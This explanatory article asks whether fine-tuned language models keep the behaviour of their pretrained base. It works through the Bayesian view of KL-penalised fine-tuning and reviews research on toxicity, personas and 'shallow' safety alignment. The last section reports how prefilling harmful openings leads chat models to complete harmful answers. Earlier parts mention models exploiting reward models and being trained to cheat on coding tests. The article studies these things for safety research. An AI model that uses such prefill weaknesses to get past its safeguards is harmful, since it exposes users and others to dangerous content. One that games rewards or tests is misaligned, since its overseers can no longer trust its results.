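# Do fine-tuned language models inherit the behaviour of their pretrained base? The evidence for and against the Bayesian view

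## Base models, fine-tuning and the Bayesian formula that links them

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It generates an answer by drawing one token at a time and appending it to the text, so it also assigns a probability to every complete answer to a prompt. Developers first pretrain the network, adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it predicts a very large body of text well. The result is a base model. In post-training, they then turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Fine-tuning means any single step of post-training, or any later training of the finished model.

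Researchers disagree about how much of the base model survives fine-tuning. One position, the Bayesian view, starts from a mathematical result about a common training objective. Under that objective, the ideal fine-tuned model is the base model's distribution over answers multiplied by a factor that favours the answers the trainers reward. The base model's distribution serves as the prior in Bayes' rule, so people call it the pretrained prior.

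### From a base model to an assistant

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, five more questions or a forum argument, depending on what its training text made likely. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a 7-billion-parameter base model trained on 5.9 trillion tokens in its main phase, then on about 100 billion tokens of selected material ("midtraining"), then on 50 billion more that included long documents. Midtraining alone raised the model's combined mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8, so even before fine-tuning, a current base model differs noticeably from a model of ordinary web text.

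Most post-training uses four methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on a much smaller set of example conversations, in which a person or another model has written a good answer. This raises the probability of those answers, token by token.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model without example answers to copy. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to score the preferred answer higher. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so a language model trained to maximise the score can end up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. To limit this, RLHF typically subtracts a penalty from the score for moving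 away from a reference model, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), uses the same kind of comparisons without a reward model or sampling. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and measures both probabilities against those given by a frozen copy of the starting model.

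Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the reward model with a program. For *Olmo 3*, a mathematics checker compares the final answer with the known one and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, while code has to pass test cases. The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of the model, went through SFT, then DPO, then this kind of reinforcement learning.

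### Measuring distance from the base

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a fine-tuned model π and a base π₀, at a prompt x, with the sum running over all possible answers y, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) ln [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

One estimates the divergence by sampling answers from the fine-tuned model, calculating how many times likelier each answer is under that model than under the base, and averaging the natural logarithms of those ratios. The result is in nats. The divergence is zero only when the two models give every answer the same probability. If the fine-tuned model always gives one particular answer that the base gives once in 1,000 tries, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

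The divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. With the fine-tuned model first, it is large when that model often produces answers that are very unlikely under the base, but stays modest when the model only stops producing some answers that are common under the base. Summing over all possible answers is infeasible, so training code estimates the divergence from sampled answers by adding up the difference in log-probability at each token.

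### The objective and its optimum

The penalised objective is expected reward minus β times the divergence from the base:

J(π) = E[ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x,y) is the reward for answer y, the expectation runs over answers drawn from π, and β sets the price, in units of reward, of each nat of departure. The proof in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the best possible π with ordinary calculus. Fix the prompt and drop x from the notation. The task is to maximise

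Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

subject to the probabilities summing to one. Add a multiplier λ for that constraint, differentiate with respect to the probability of a single answer, and set the result to zero:

r(y) − β ( ln [ π(y) / π₀(y) ] + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for the logarithm gives

ln π(y) = ln π₀(y) + r(y)/β + c

where c is the same for every answer. Exponentiate both sides, choose c so that the probabilities sum to one, and restore the prompt:

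π∗(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all answers. It does nothing except make the total come to one.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the same result by rearranging the objective into β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π∗). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π∗, so the optimum is unique. The rearrangement also shows that if a network cannot represent π∗ exactly, maximising the objective brings it as close to π∗ as possible, as measured by KL(π ‖ π∗).

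### Why this is Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule makes the posterior probability of a hypothesis proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the evidence under that hypothesis. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) matches each term in the formula for the optimum to a term in Bayes' rule. The prior is π₀, the likelihood is exp(r/β), the normalising constant is Z, and the posterior is π∗.

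To make the likelihood a real probability, they introduce a yes-or-no variable for optimality and set the probability of "yes", given a text, to exp(r). Rewards must be at or below zero so that this probability never exceeds one. Any reward with an upper limit can meet this condition, because subtracting a constant from every reward rescales Z but doesn't change π∗. In their example, r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With β at 1, π∗ is then exactly the base model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive.

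However, the trainers stipulate the likelihood by choosing r and β. Nobody observes the event on which the model supposedly conditions, and halving β has the same effect as counting the same evidence twice. The Bayesian reading therefore specifies the form of the ideal result but does not ensure that the evidence was good. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account also does not explain why reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and that it offers little help in choosing settings such as β.

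The Bayesian reading separates two ways of failing. Trainers can aim at the wrong posterior, or they can aim at the right one and fail to reach it. The reading also explains why the objective includes the penalty. Without it, the best model under the objective puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer or answers. Korbak and colleagues list translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation among the tasks where researchers have seen such a collapse in fluency and variety.

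### A worked example

Take a prompt to which the base gives a harmful answer 60% of the time. Every harmless answer earns a reward of 1, every harmful answer earns 0, and β is 0.1. Dividing the formula for harmful answers by the formula for harmless ones cancels Z and leaves a rule about odds:

odds of harm after training = (0.6 / 0.4) × e^(−1/0.1) = 1.5 / 22,026 ≈ 0.00007

The share of harmful answers drops from 60% to about 0.007%. The penalty for moving 0.92 nats from the base is 0.09 units of reward, compared with a gain of 0.6 in expected reward. Other values of β give the following results:

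| β | Chance of a harmful answer | KL from the base (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.007% | 0.92 |
| 0.04 | 2 in 100 billion | 0.92 |

The last column levels off because it has an upper limit. Dymetman proves that as β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the base model with the unacceptable answers removed and the rest scaled up in proportion. The distance to that filtered model is minus the logarithm of the share of acceptable answers in the base, here −ln 0.4, or 0.92 nats. The distance is small in this example because the base was already harmless 40% of the time. If it had been harmless once in 1,000 tries, removing nearly all the harm would have required a distance close to 6.9 nats.

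The probability of a harmful answer stays above zero at any positive β, because the exponential of a finite number is positive. At β = 0.1, a million responses to this prompt would still include about 68 harmful answers on average. If the base model gave one harmful answer twice as often as another, the ideal fine-tuned model does too. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an answer with exactly zero probability under the reference stays at zero, though the output layer of a standard language model gives every token a nonzero probability.

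A strong enough prior can also outweigh the reward. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the optimum in log-odds form, where the fine-tuned model's log-odds between two answers equal the base model's plus the difference in reward divided by β. With the numbers above, the reward term is 10 nats, so the ideal fine-tuned model would still favour a particular harmful answer over a particular harmless one if the base favoured it by more than about 22,000 to 1.

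A β of 0.1 is realistic. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to assist with peer review, uses that value. But the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The same value of 0.1 may therefore constrain the model far more in one training recipe than in another.

### Which methods meet the formula's premise

RLHF with a KL penalty has the right objective for the Bayesian formula, but its reference model is usually the SFT model, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, *From Approximation to Emergence* and *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) all note. In that case, π₀ in the formula has already had some assistant training, and the pretrained distribution affects the result indirectly, through whatever SFT left of it.

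DPO meets the premise by construction. Solving the formula for the reward gives β ln(π∗/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO substitutes this expression into a standard model of human preference, in which the chance of preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two rewards. The prompt-only term cancels, leaving a loss that developers can minimise directly on pairs of answers. The reference is again usually the SFT model.

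*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that the guarantee holds when the network can express the true reward function, and that real networks generally cannot, because they have far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers. In the paper's example, with three possible answers and one adjustable parameter, DPO lowers the probability of the best answer and leaves the average reward below that of the starting model, even with unlimited clean data. Yang and colleagues argue instead that when the reference model prefers the wrong answer strongly enough, DPO can reduce its loss while still preferring that answer. On the question of inheritance, this second objection hardly counts against the formula, since they find that the penalised RLHF optimum also keeps the wrong preference in that case, where the prior again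 outweighs the evidence.

SFT does not meet the premise. The divergence it minimises is between the example answers and the model, and does not involve the base. With unlimited data and training, the optimum is the distribution of the examples. The base matters only because training starts from its weights and stops early. Olmo 3's developers, for instance, ran SFT for two passes over the data to avoid overfitting.

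The Bayesian formula also doesn't cover reinforcement learning without a penalty (β = 0). If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, every distribution over correct answers gets the same score, whether it repeats one answer or keeps all the variety of the base. The base still supplies the starting weights and the first answers to be sampled and reinforced. Many recipes also clip each update so that the model cannot move far from the version that produced the latest samples. But that version changes during training too, so many small updates can take the model far from the base.

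Even with a penalty, training only approximates the optimum, and Dymetman argues that the approximation tends to lose variety in a way the formula itself does not predict. In one of his toy cases, a candidate model gives valid answers 93% of the time and otherwise closely matches the filtered base. A second candidate is valid 98% of the time but puts nearly all its probability on one answer. For small β, the objective ranks the second higher. A network that cannot represent the ideal distribution will therefore tend to collapse onto a few valid answers, and onto fewer as β gets smaller.

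### What recipes of 2025 and 2026 do about the penalty

Some published recipes keep the KL term and others drop it. The reinforcement learning stage of *Olmo 3* has none. Its developers call the removal "a common practice", say that it permits less restricted updates, and report no instability or over-optimisation as a result. Of the three stages behind Olmo 3 Think, only DPO has the form of the Bayesian formula. Smaller projects have also dropped the term. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, sets the KL coefficient to 0.0. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for advanced science and mathematics problems, dropped the reference model because two copies would not fit in the memory of its two graphics processors.

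Other papers keep the KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses a corrected estimator and varies the penalty's strength by subject. It reports that a weak penalty, or none, could work better for mathematics. *ReviewGuard* applies its penalty against the frozen model from its first stage of training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO without a KL term collapsed when rewards were sparse, with error rising during training. However, those controlled runs started from scratch and penalised distance from a recent snapshot of the same model. They show that a penalty can steady training, but they do not test whether it anchors a model to its pretrained distribution.

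*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses another kind of KL term. DeepSeek first trained specialist models for different domains with SFT and GRPO. It then trained a single model, on that model's own outputs, to minimise a weighted sum of KL divergences from more than ten of these teachers. The distribution that exactly minimises such a sum is a weighted geometric average of the teachers' distributions, so in this last stage the specialists take the place of the base model in the formula. All of these recipes are open, and they are weak evidence about how companies train their closed models.

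## What it means for a fine-tuned model to inherit a behaviour

Experiments rarely compare whole distributions over answers. Most follow one behaviour, such as swearing or refusing a request, and count how often it appears before and after fine-tuning. A behaviour of the base model can end up in one of four conditions:

- Kept: the fine-tuned model shows it about as often as the base did, in the same circumstances.
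- Reweighted: it becomes more or less probable wherever it used to occur, and the machinery that produces it stays in place.
- Masked in some contexts: its probability drops in contexts that resemble the fine-tuning data, and stays near the base's level elsewhere.
- Rewritten: fine-tuning changes, removes or replaces the machinery.

"Machinery" means the weights and internal activity that produce the behaviour. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change geometrically. When a model shows a behaviour, its internal activity falls in a characteristic region of a much larger space. The paper calls a change rewriting if fine-tuning moves this region, and reweighting if fine-tuning changes how often the activity enters the region or how strongly the output responds when it does.

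Masking is reweighting that depends on context, so the two differ by degree. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure this dependence on context for newly trained behaviours. They take the rate of a behaviour under the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) used in training and subtract its average rate under other system prompts. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to accept harmful requests without a system prompt, acceptance rose from 0% to 100%. Adding an instruction to refuse such requests reduced it to 26%.

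### A model that stops swearing

Suppose a base model swears in 20% of its replies to angry customers. A company fine-tunes it on polite customer-service conversations, and the rate falls to 0.1%. On those prompts, at least, the model has not kept the behaviour. But the training may have cut the odds of swearing about 250-fold everywhere, or only for messages that look like complaints. It may also have destroyed the network's ability to produce insults. All three models would score 0.1% on the company's test, and it takes other tests to tell them apart:

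| Test | Reweighted | Masked | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to angry customers | 0.1% swearing | 0.1% swearing | 0.1% swearing |
| Dialogue for a film about a bar fight | Less swearing than from the base | As much as from the base | Little swearing, or unconvincing swearing |
| Customer prompt with many examples of swearing replies | Swearing returns | Swearing returns | At most, copied swearwords |
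| Brief retraining on swearing replies | Fast return | Fast return | About as slow as in a model that never swore |

These are tendencies, and the last test needs a comparison model, because a capable network might pick up any style quickly.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) ran something close to this experiment, using DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a base model from 2019, less toxic. The reference model was the original GPT-2 medium, so the prior in the formula was the pretrained one. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. After the word "Holy", the base model's most likely next token was a swearword. After training, that word ranked fourth, behind "cow", "crap" and "Grail". The parts of the network that promote swearwords had barely changed but were less active, and the researchers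 could easily reactivate them.

That looks like reweighting, although the training only halved the toxicity score. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, later found that these parts account for 2.5% to 24% of the reduction across four models. Most of it came from small shifts in activity spread over many other neurons. This changes the explanation of how DPO suppresses swearing, but gives no reason to think that DPO removed the mechanism that produces it.

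### Two Bayesian claims

People use "Bayesian" for two easily confused claims about fine-tuning, one about outputs and the other about speakers.

Output reweighting, derived in the previous section, means that at each training prompt the ideal model multiplies the base's probabilities by a factor that depends on reward. The objective is a sum of separate terms, one for each training prompt, so two models that agree on all of those prompts get the same score, however much they differ on others. The formula does not cover a real network's behaviour on other prompts, which depends on how its shared weights generalise.

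Speaker conditioning is the claim that fine-tuning updates hypotheses about who is speaking. It treats the base model's prediction as a mixture over possible speakers h:

π₀(y|x) = Σ p(h|x) p(y|x,h)

Fine-tuning on n examples then multiplies the weight of each speaker by the probability that this speaker would have given those answers:

p(h | examples) ∝ p(h) × p(y₁|x₁,h) × … × p(yₙ|xₙ,h)

The same speakers can turn up under any prompt, so the new weights also change the answers to prompts outside the training data.

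For example, suppose the base model mixes two equally likely speakers. A professional swears in 1% of replies to customers and 2% of lines of pub banter, and a hothead swears in 20% and 40%. Each reply without swearing in the fine-tuning data favours the professional by 0.99 to 0.80. After 20 such replies, the odds are about 71 to 1 in favour of the professional, and the chance of swearing in a line of pub banter has fallen from 21% to 2.5%, though the data contained no banter.

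Suppose there is also a third speaker, who is as polite to customers as the professional but swears as much as the hothead in the pub. If all three are equally likely at the start, the examples favour this speaker exactly as much as the professional, and swearing in pub banter falls only from 27% to 21%. This looks like masking, whereas the first case looks like reweighting everywhere. Speaker conditioning therefore predicts little until someone specifies which speakers the base contains and how likely each one is.

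Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call speaker conditioning the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view and judge it "somewhat too strong" for the evidence. They favour the looser persona selection model, in which post-training can teach new capabilities.

Part of the evidence from Marks and colleagues comes from coin flips. They wrote a user message telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it would get a harmless task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails, and they cut the message off just before the result. In one case the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 such messages, its base model typically gave both results about the same probability. The model was completing the user's text, so if fine-tuning had only updated its picture of the Assistant's character, heads and tails should have stayed about equally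 likely. Marks and colleagues also cite internal features that researchers have found only in post-trained models.

They suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over to other speakers, or that the model has learned to predict situations that turn out as the Assistant would prefer. But the second suggestion is a hypothesis that conditioning could favour. Speaker conditioning can fit almost any result if people can choose the hypotheses after seeing the result.

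Speaker conditioning also assumes that the network represents something like a distribution over speakers. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) treats a similar assumption as a hypothesis about the network's internals. It cites evidence that trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, maintain and update such a distribution as they process a prompt. That evidence concerns a network with fixed weights, but fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effect may be different.

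Some direct evidence suggests that how widely a trained behaviour spreads depends on the character the model is playing during training. Zhao and colleagues trained each of two models to show four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and cheating on coding tests, under 15 system prompts. The further the prompt's character was from the model's default one, the more the behaviour tended to stay confined to that prompt, with correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

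They also changed that distance experimentally. Cheating taught under a "playful" prompt was normally 18.5 percentage points more common under that prompt than under others. When they first trained the model to answer under the playful prompt as it would by default, the gap disappeared. Output reweighting does not explain this. However, all the models had already been post-trained, so the experiment does not test the pretrained prior.

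*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) gives a more mixed result. In five post-trained models, the rate of an unsafe persona on the trained prompts often predicted its rate in untrained domains. But the relationship was steeper when fine-tuning could change only early layers of the network than when it could change only later ones. A purely Bayesian update would depend on the examples and the prior, not on which layers could change.

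### Four predictions and what would refute them

Output reweighting makes four predictions about a model that reaches the optimum. "Base" here means whatever reference model the penalty uses.

1. Nothing the base could say reaches probability zero.
2. The odds between two equally rewarded answers stay as they were.
3. The change sits where the reward discriminates between answers.
4. The same fine-tuning on a different prior gives a different model.

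*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the general form of the first prediction: if the reference gives every output some probability, so does the optimum. This prediction is nearly useless as a test, because the output layer gives every output some probability even if training has destroyed the mechanism behind a behaviour. Sampling also can't show that a behaviour's probability is zero, since 1,000 answers without a swearword are still compatible with a true rate of 0.3%.

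The formula limits how far fine-tuning can reduce the probability of an answer. The log-probability changes by r/β − ln Z. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ln Z is at most 1/β, so no answer can lose more than 1/β nats. With β at 0.1, the limit is 10 nats, which means the probability can fall by a factor of at most about 22,000. For a 200-token answer, that averages only 0.05 nats per token. Anyone with access to both the base and fine-tuned models can calculate an answer's probability under each, and a larger fall would show that the fine-tuned model is not at the optimum.

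The second prediction follows from the earlier rule about odds, since equal rewards cancel. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that lowering β does not improve the rarer answer's odds against an equally rewarded one. Two answers with the same reward whose odds changed during fine-tuning would refute the prediction. The rewards must match closely, because at a β of 0.001, GX-Chen and colleagues' example of a weak penalty, a difference of 0.01 in reward multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

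A loss of variety is not enough to refute the Bayesian view. If the base model prefers one correct answer to another by 99 to 1, removing all the wrong answers preserves those odds but leaves a model that almost always gives the same answer. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that common settings make collapse part of the training target. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and that the KL penalty only opposes it. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes concentration on a single solution as well documented in reinforcement learning. These findings don't establish whether the odds between equally rewarded answers changed. Researchers would have to measure those odds directly.

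There is reason to expect the odds between two equally correct answers to change when training has no KL penalty. In the simplest case, with one adjustable score per answer, each gradient step raises a correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so the more common answer gains probability relative to the other. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* includes a toy problem with 100 possible actions, in which two separate groups of actions earn the same reward. GRPO with any positive KL penalty kept both groups. Self-distillation, which trains a model to match a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer, collapsed onto the group that the base slightly favoured, however strong the penalty. The formula doesn't cover self-distillation, whose optimum can widen the base's odds, but the collapse shows what a failure of the prediction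 would look like.

The two Bayesian claims also lead to different predictions here. Suppose the professional prefers "Good afternoon" to "Hey" by ten to one, the hothead has the opposite preference, and the base uses both greetings equally often. If reward depends only on swearing, output reweighting barely changes how often each greeting appears. The base swears more often after "Hey", so removing every reply that contains swearing makes "Good afternoon" about 1.2 times as likely as "Hey". This is already the ratio among the base's clean replies. If the 20 clean replies shift the odds to 71 to 1 in favour of the professional, speaker conditioning makes "Good afternoon" nearly nine times as likely as "Hey". A shift that large would be evidence for speaker conditioning over output reweighting.

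For the third prediction, consider a prompt to which every answer earns the same reward. The exponential factor is then the same for all of them, and Z cancels it, so the base's distribution comes through unchanged. Something similar holds for each token within an answer. Let V(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over the base's ways of completing a prefix s, the part of the answer already written. The optimal probability of the next token t is

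π∗(t|s) = π₀(t|s) V(s,t) / V(s)

where V(s,t) is the same average after adding t. A token whose choice makes no difference to later reward keeps its old probability.

Suppose the base swears equally often whichever opening hours it gives. A reward that penalises only swearing should then not change the model's claims about opening hours, at least on the training prompts, and a systematic change in them would refute the prediction. Features that correlate with swearing in the base's replies, as careless spelling might, can shift just as the greetings do. The test requires the actual reward function, because a description of what the trainers wanted may leave things out. For example, if the people who compared answers also preferred longer ones, the formula would predict longer replies.

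The fourth prediction follows from both Bayesian claims, and output reweighting makes it quantitative. If the odds of a harmful answer are k times as high in one base as in another, they should still be k times as high after identical fine-tuning. Two bases that started with different odds and ended up with the same odds would refute this.

The difference can be hard to see in percentages, though. The base in the earlier worked example gave harmful answers 60% of the time. If another base gave them 6% of the time, then with β at 0.1 the two models' rates after training would be about 7 in 100,000 and 3 in a million. The odds would still differ by a factor of more than 20, but a test with 1,000 answers would probably find no harm in either model. The comparison also requires the same fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, each model generates its own training answers, so this means using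 the same reward function and penalty, and training both models enough to approach their optima.

### Rival explanations

A fine-tuned model can resemble its base for reasons unrelated to Bayes' rule, the simplest being that developers trained it too little. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) fits a curve to how a model's predictions improve as its prompt includes more examples of a task. The curve has separate terms for the task's prior probability and the model's knowledge of the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples in the prompt still brought the behaviour back. If each example is twice as probable under the harmful task as under the alternative, ten examples cancel a thousandfold cut in the prior.

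Arora and colleagues suggest that this apparent strong support for reweighting may arise because instruction tuning used too little computation, compared with pretraining, to change more than the prior. Results from their toy models support this explanation. They pretrained small networks on text from five artificial sources and fine-tuned them on one. With enough supervised fine-tuning, the networks got worse at predicting the other four, and DPO even worsened their predictions for the favoured source. Curves without a Bayesian basis fitted the real models about as well as the Bayesian one, and Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

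Stopping training early can also have a similar effect to a KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with ending training at a chosen KL divergence. Training for much longer with the penalty in place would help to distinguish the explanations, because a model near the formula's optimum should settle at some distance from the base, while an undertrained one should keep moving.

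Inheritance could also mean that fine-tuning changes the model's parameters only slightly. Yang, Sondej and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the weight vectors they compared before and after DPO (1 means the same direction), and thought KL regularisation was the likely cause. But in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, training converged after about 6,000 pairs of texts, and a short run with small steps can leave weights almost unchanged under any objective. The KL term also constrains weights only indirectly, through the model's outputs. Repeating the run with a weaker KL penalty (a lower β) and everything else fixed would show how much the penalty contributed.

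The fine-tuning data may also cover too few contexts. Marks and colleagues say that essentially all post-training consists of dialogues between a user and the Assistant. When they left out the chat formatting from a request for a poem about cats, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as part of a code notebook's metadata, much as a base model might. Almost any training method could leave old behaviour intact in contexts its data didn't cover, so such cases are only weak evidence for the Bayesian view, even though they are good evidence that the behaviour survived. If the behaviour disappeared once developers added the missing contexts to the training data, narrow coverage would be the better explanation.

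Web text now contains transcripts and descriptions of earlier AI assistants, which Marks and colleagues think influence the personas of current ones. A base model asked to act as an assistant may therefore resemble its fine-tuned version partly because it learned from the outputs of older fine-tuned models. The posterior formula could still hold, but some of what looks like inheritance from human writing would come from the post-training of those older models. Repeating the comparison with a base model trained only on text from before chatbots became common could help estimate how much.

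## How far into an answer safety training reaches

Masking can also happen within a single answer. A chat model that almost always opens with a refusal might still behave like its base model from the tenth token on. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) call this pattern "shallow safety alignment", meaning that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

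### Chat models and their bases, token by token

Qi and colleagues studied the base and chat versions of two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark. GPT-4 then scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. None of the Llama chat model's answers were harmful, and 2.1% of the Gemma chat model's were. Both models refused in stock phrases. Llama's chat version began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's began 96.7% with "I am unable".

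The base models answered most of the same instructions harmfully. But when the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal, the rest of the answer was usually harmless:

| Opening words supplied | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
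| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models could already continue a refusal once it had begun, presumably because refusals in ordinary writing seldom end in compliance, but they did not tend to start one. Safety training could therefore achieve nearly all of its measured effect by changing only the first few tokens of an answer.

To test this, Qi and colleagues collected harmful answers to the 330 instructions from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards. At each token of these answers, they calculated the KL divergence between the chat model's next-token distribution and the base model's. For both model families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. The chat models' behaviour was consistent with this pattern. When given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama's chat version completed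 it harmfully in 42.1% of cases, compared with 51.5% after 10 tokens, 56.1% after 20 and 57.0% after 40.

### What the formula predicts at each token

The previous section stated the formula's rule for the next token in terms of V(s), the average of exp(r/β) over the base's ways of completing a prefix s. The rule follows from adding up the ideal model's probabilities for all the answers y that begin with s:

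π∗(s) = Σ π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z = π₀(s) V(s) / Z

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this step in its proof. The same equation holds for the prefix extended by one token t. Dividing the longer prefix's probability by the shorter one's cancels Z and gives the rule:

π∗(t|s) = π₀(t|s) × V(s,t) / V(s)

*GIST* (2026) points out that a token becomes more likely than it was under the base exactly when it raises V. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses a related rule that scores a partial answer by the average reward of the base's completions of it.

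To apply this to refusals, we can treat the rates for base Llama as the chances on a single prompt and use the reward from the first worked example (1 for a harmless answer, 0 for a harmful one), with β at 0.1. At the start of the answer, the base has a 31.4% chance of being harmless, so V is about 6,900. After "I cannot fulfill", the chance is 94.6% and V is about 20,800. The ideal model is therefore about three times as likely as the base to produce this opening, and V can rise by less than 6% afterwards. The ideal model's KL from the base is about 1.16 nats over the whole answer, but only 0.06 nats over everything that follows the opening. The formula predicts a low KL once a refusal has begun, so a low KL there is not a sign of poor training.

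However, the same calculation suggests that the stock phrases have another source. Under this reward, no opening can become more than about 3.2 times as likely as it was in the base. For Llama's chat version to use the two phrases in 96.1% of its answers through filtering alone, the base would already have to use them in 30% of its answers, which would be nearly all of its harmless ones. That seems unlikely, so the phrases more probably come from the SFT examples or from a reward that favours explicit refusals.

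Harmful openings are the more revealing case. Suppose that a base model opens 30% of its answers with a refusal, which it always completes, and 70% with harmful text, from which it turns back once in 100 times. Suppose also that turning back earns the full reward of 1. The table compares the formula's exact optimum with the best possible shallow model, which can choose its opening freely but must follow the base after that:

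| | Exact optimum | Best shallow model |
|---|---|---|
| Opens harmfully | 2.3% | 0.012% |
| Turns back after a harmful opening | 99.6% | 1% |
| Harmful answers overall | 0.010% | 0.012% |
| Value of the penalised objective | 0.882 | 0.880 |

An exact posterior would nearly always recover from a harmful opening. It would even begin some answers harmfully and then recover, because such answers are harmless overall and the base model sometimes writes them. Llama's chat version completed 57% of answers harmfully after an opening of 40 harmful tokens. If every prompt were alike, an exact posterior at this β would match that rate only if the base model recovered from such openings about once in 29,000 tries.

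The failure to recover counts against exact inference if recovering earns more reward than continuing. The low KL on later harmful tokens is weaker evidence than the failure, because an exact posterior could divide its probability of recovering among hundreds of tokens, with only a little at each.

### Why training might stop at the opening

The table also shows why training could miss the exact optimum. The two models differ by only 0.002 in the objective and give almost the same number of harmful answers, so a developer who tests them on ordinary prompts would hardly notice the difference. A mistake after a given prefix lowers the objective in proportion to how often the model writes that prefix. In the example, following the base after a harmful opening lowers the reward by about half a unit each time. But the shallow model opens harmfully only once in about 8,500 answers, so the average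 reduction is about 0.00006.

Qi and colleagues give the same explanation in terms of data. People who write SFT examples don't naturally write answers that start to help with a crime and then refuse. In RLHF, once the model reliably begins its answers with a refusal, harmful openings rarely come up. DPO does train on complete harmful answers, as the rejected half of each pair. But its loss depends on the probability of the whole answer, so lowering the first token's log-probability by 10 nats reduces the loss as much as lowering the log-probability of each of 200 tokens by 0.05 nats.

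Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (2026), look instead at gradients, which determine how each weight changes in a training step. They argue that early tokens are context for every later prediction, so the weights that produce them receive gradients from many terms of the loss. Later tokens contribute only to their own terms, and their signal weakens over a long context. On this account, safety training starts to change the later part of an answer but does not complete the change.

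Their measurements on Llama 3.1 8B show the KL divergence between the aligned and base models falling from about 1.8 to about 0.5 over the first 20 tokens. They also count "base-favoured" tokens, which the base model rates as more probable than the aligned model does. These are mostly punctuation and formatting, and they are more common after harmful prompts than benign ones. We can infer little about safety from the count alone, because whenever two distributions differ, each gives some tokens a higher probability than the other does.

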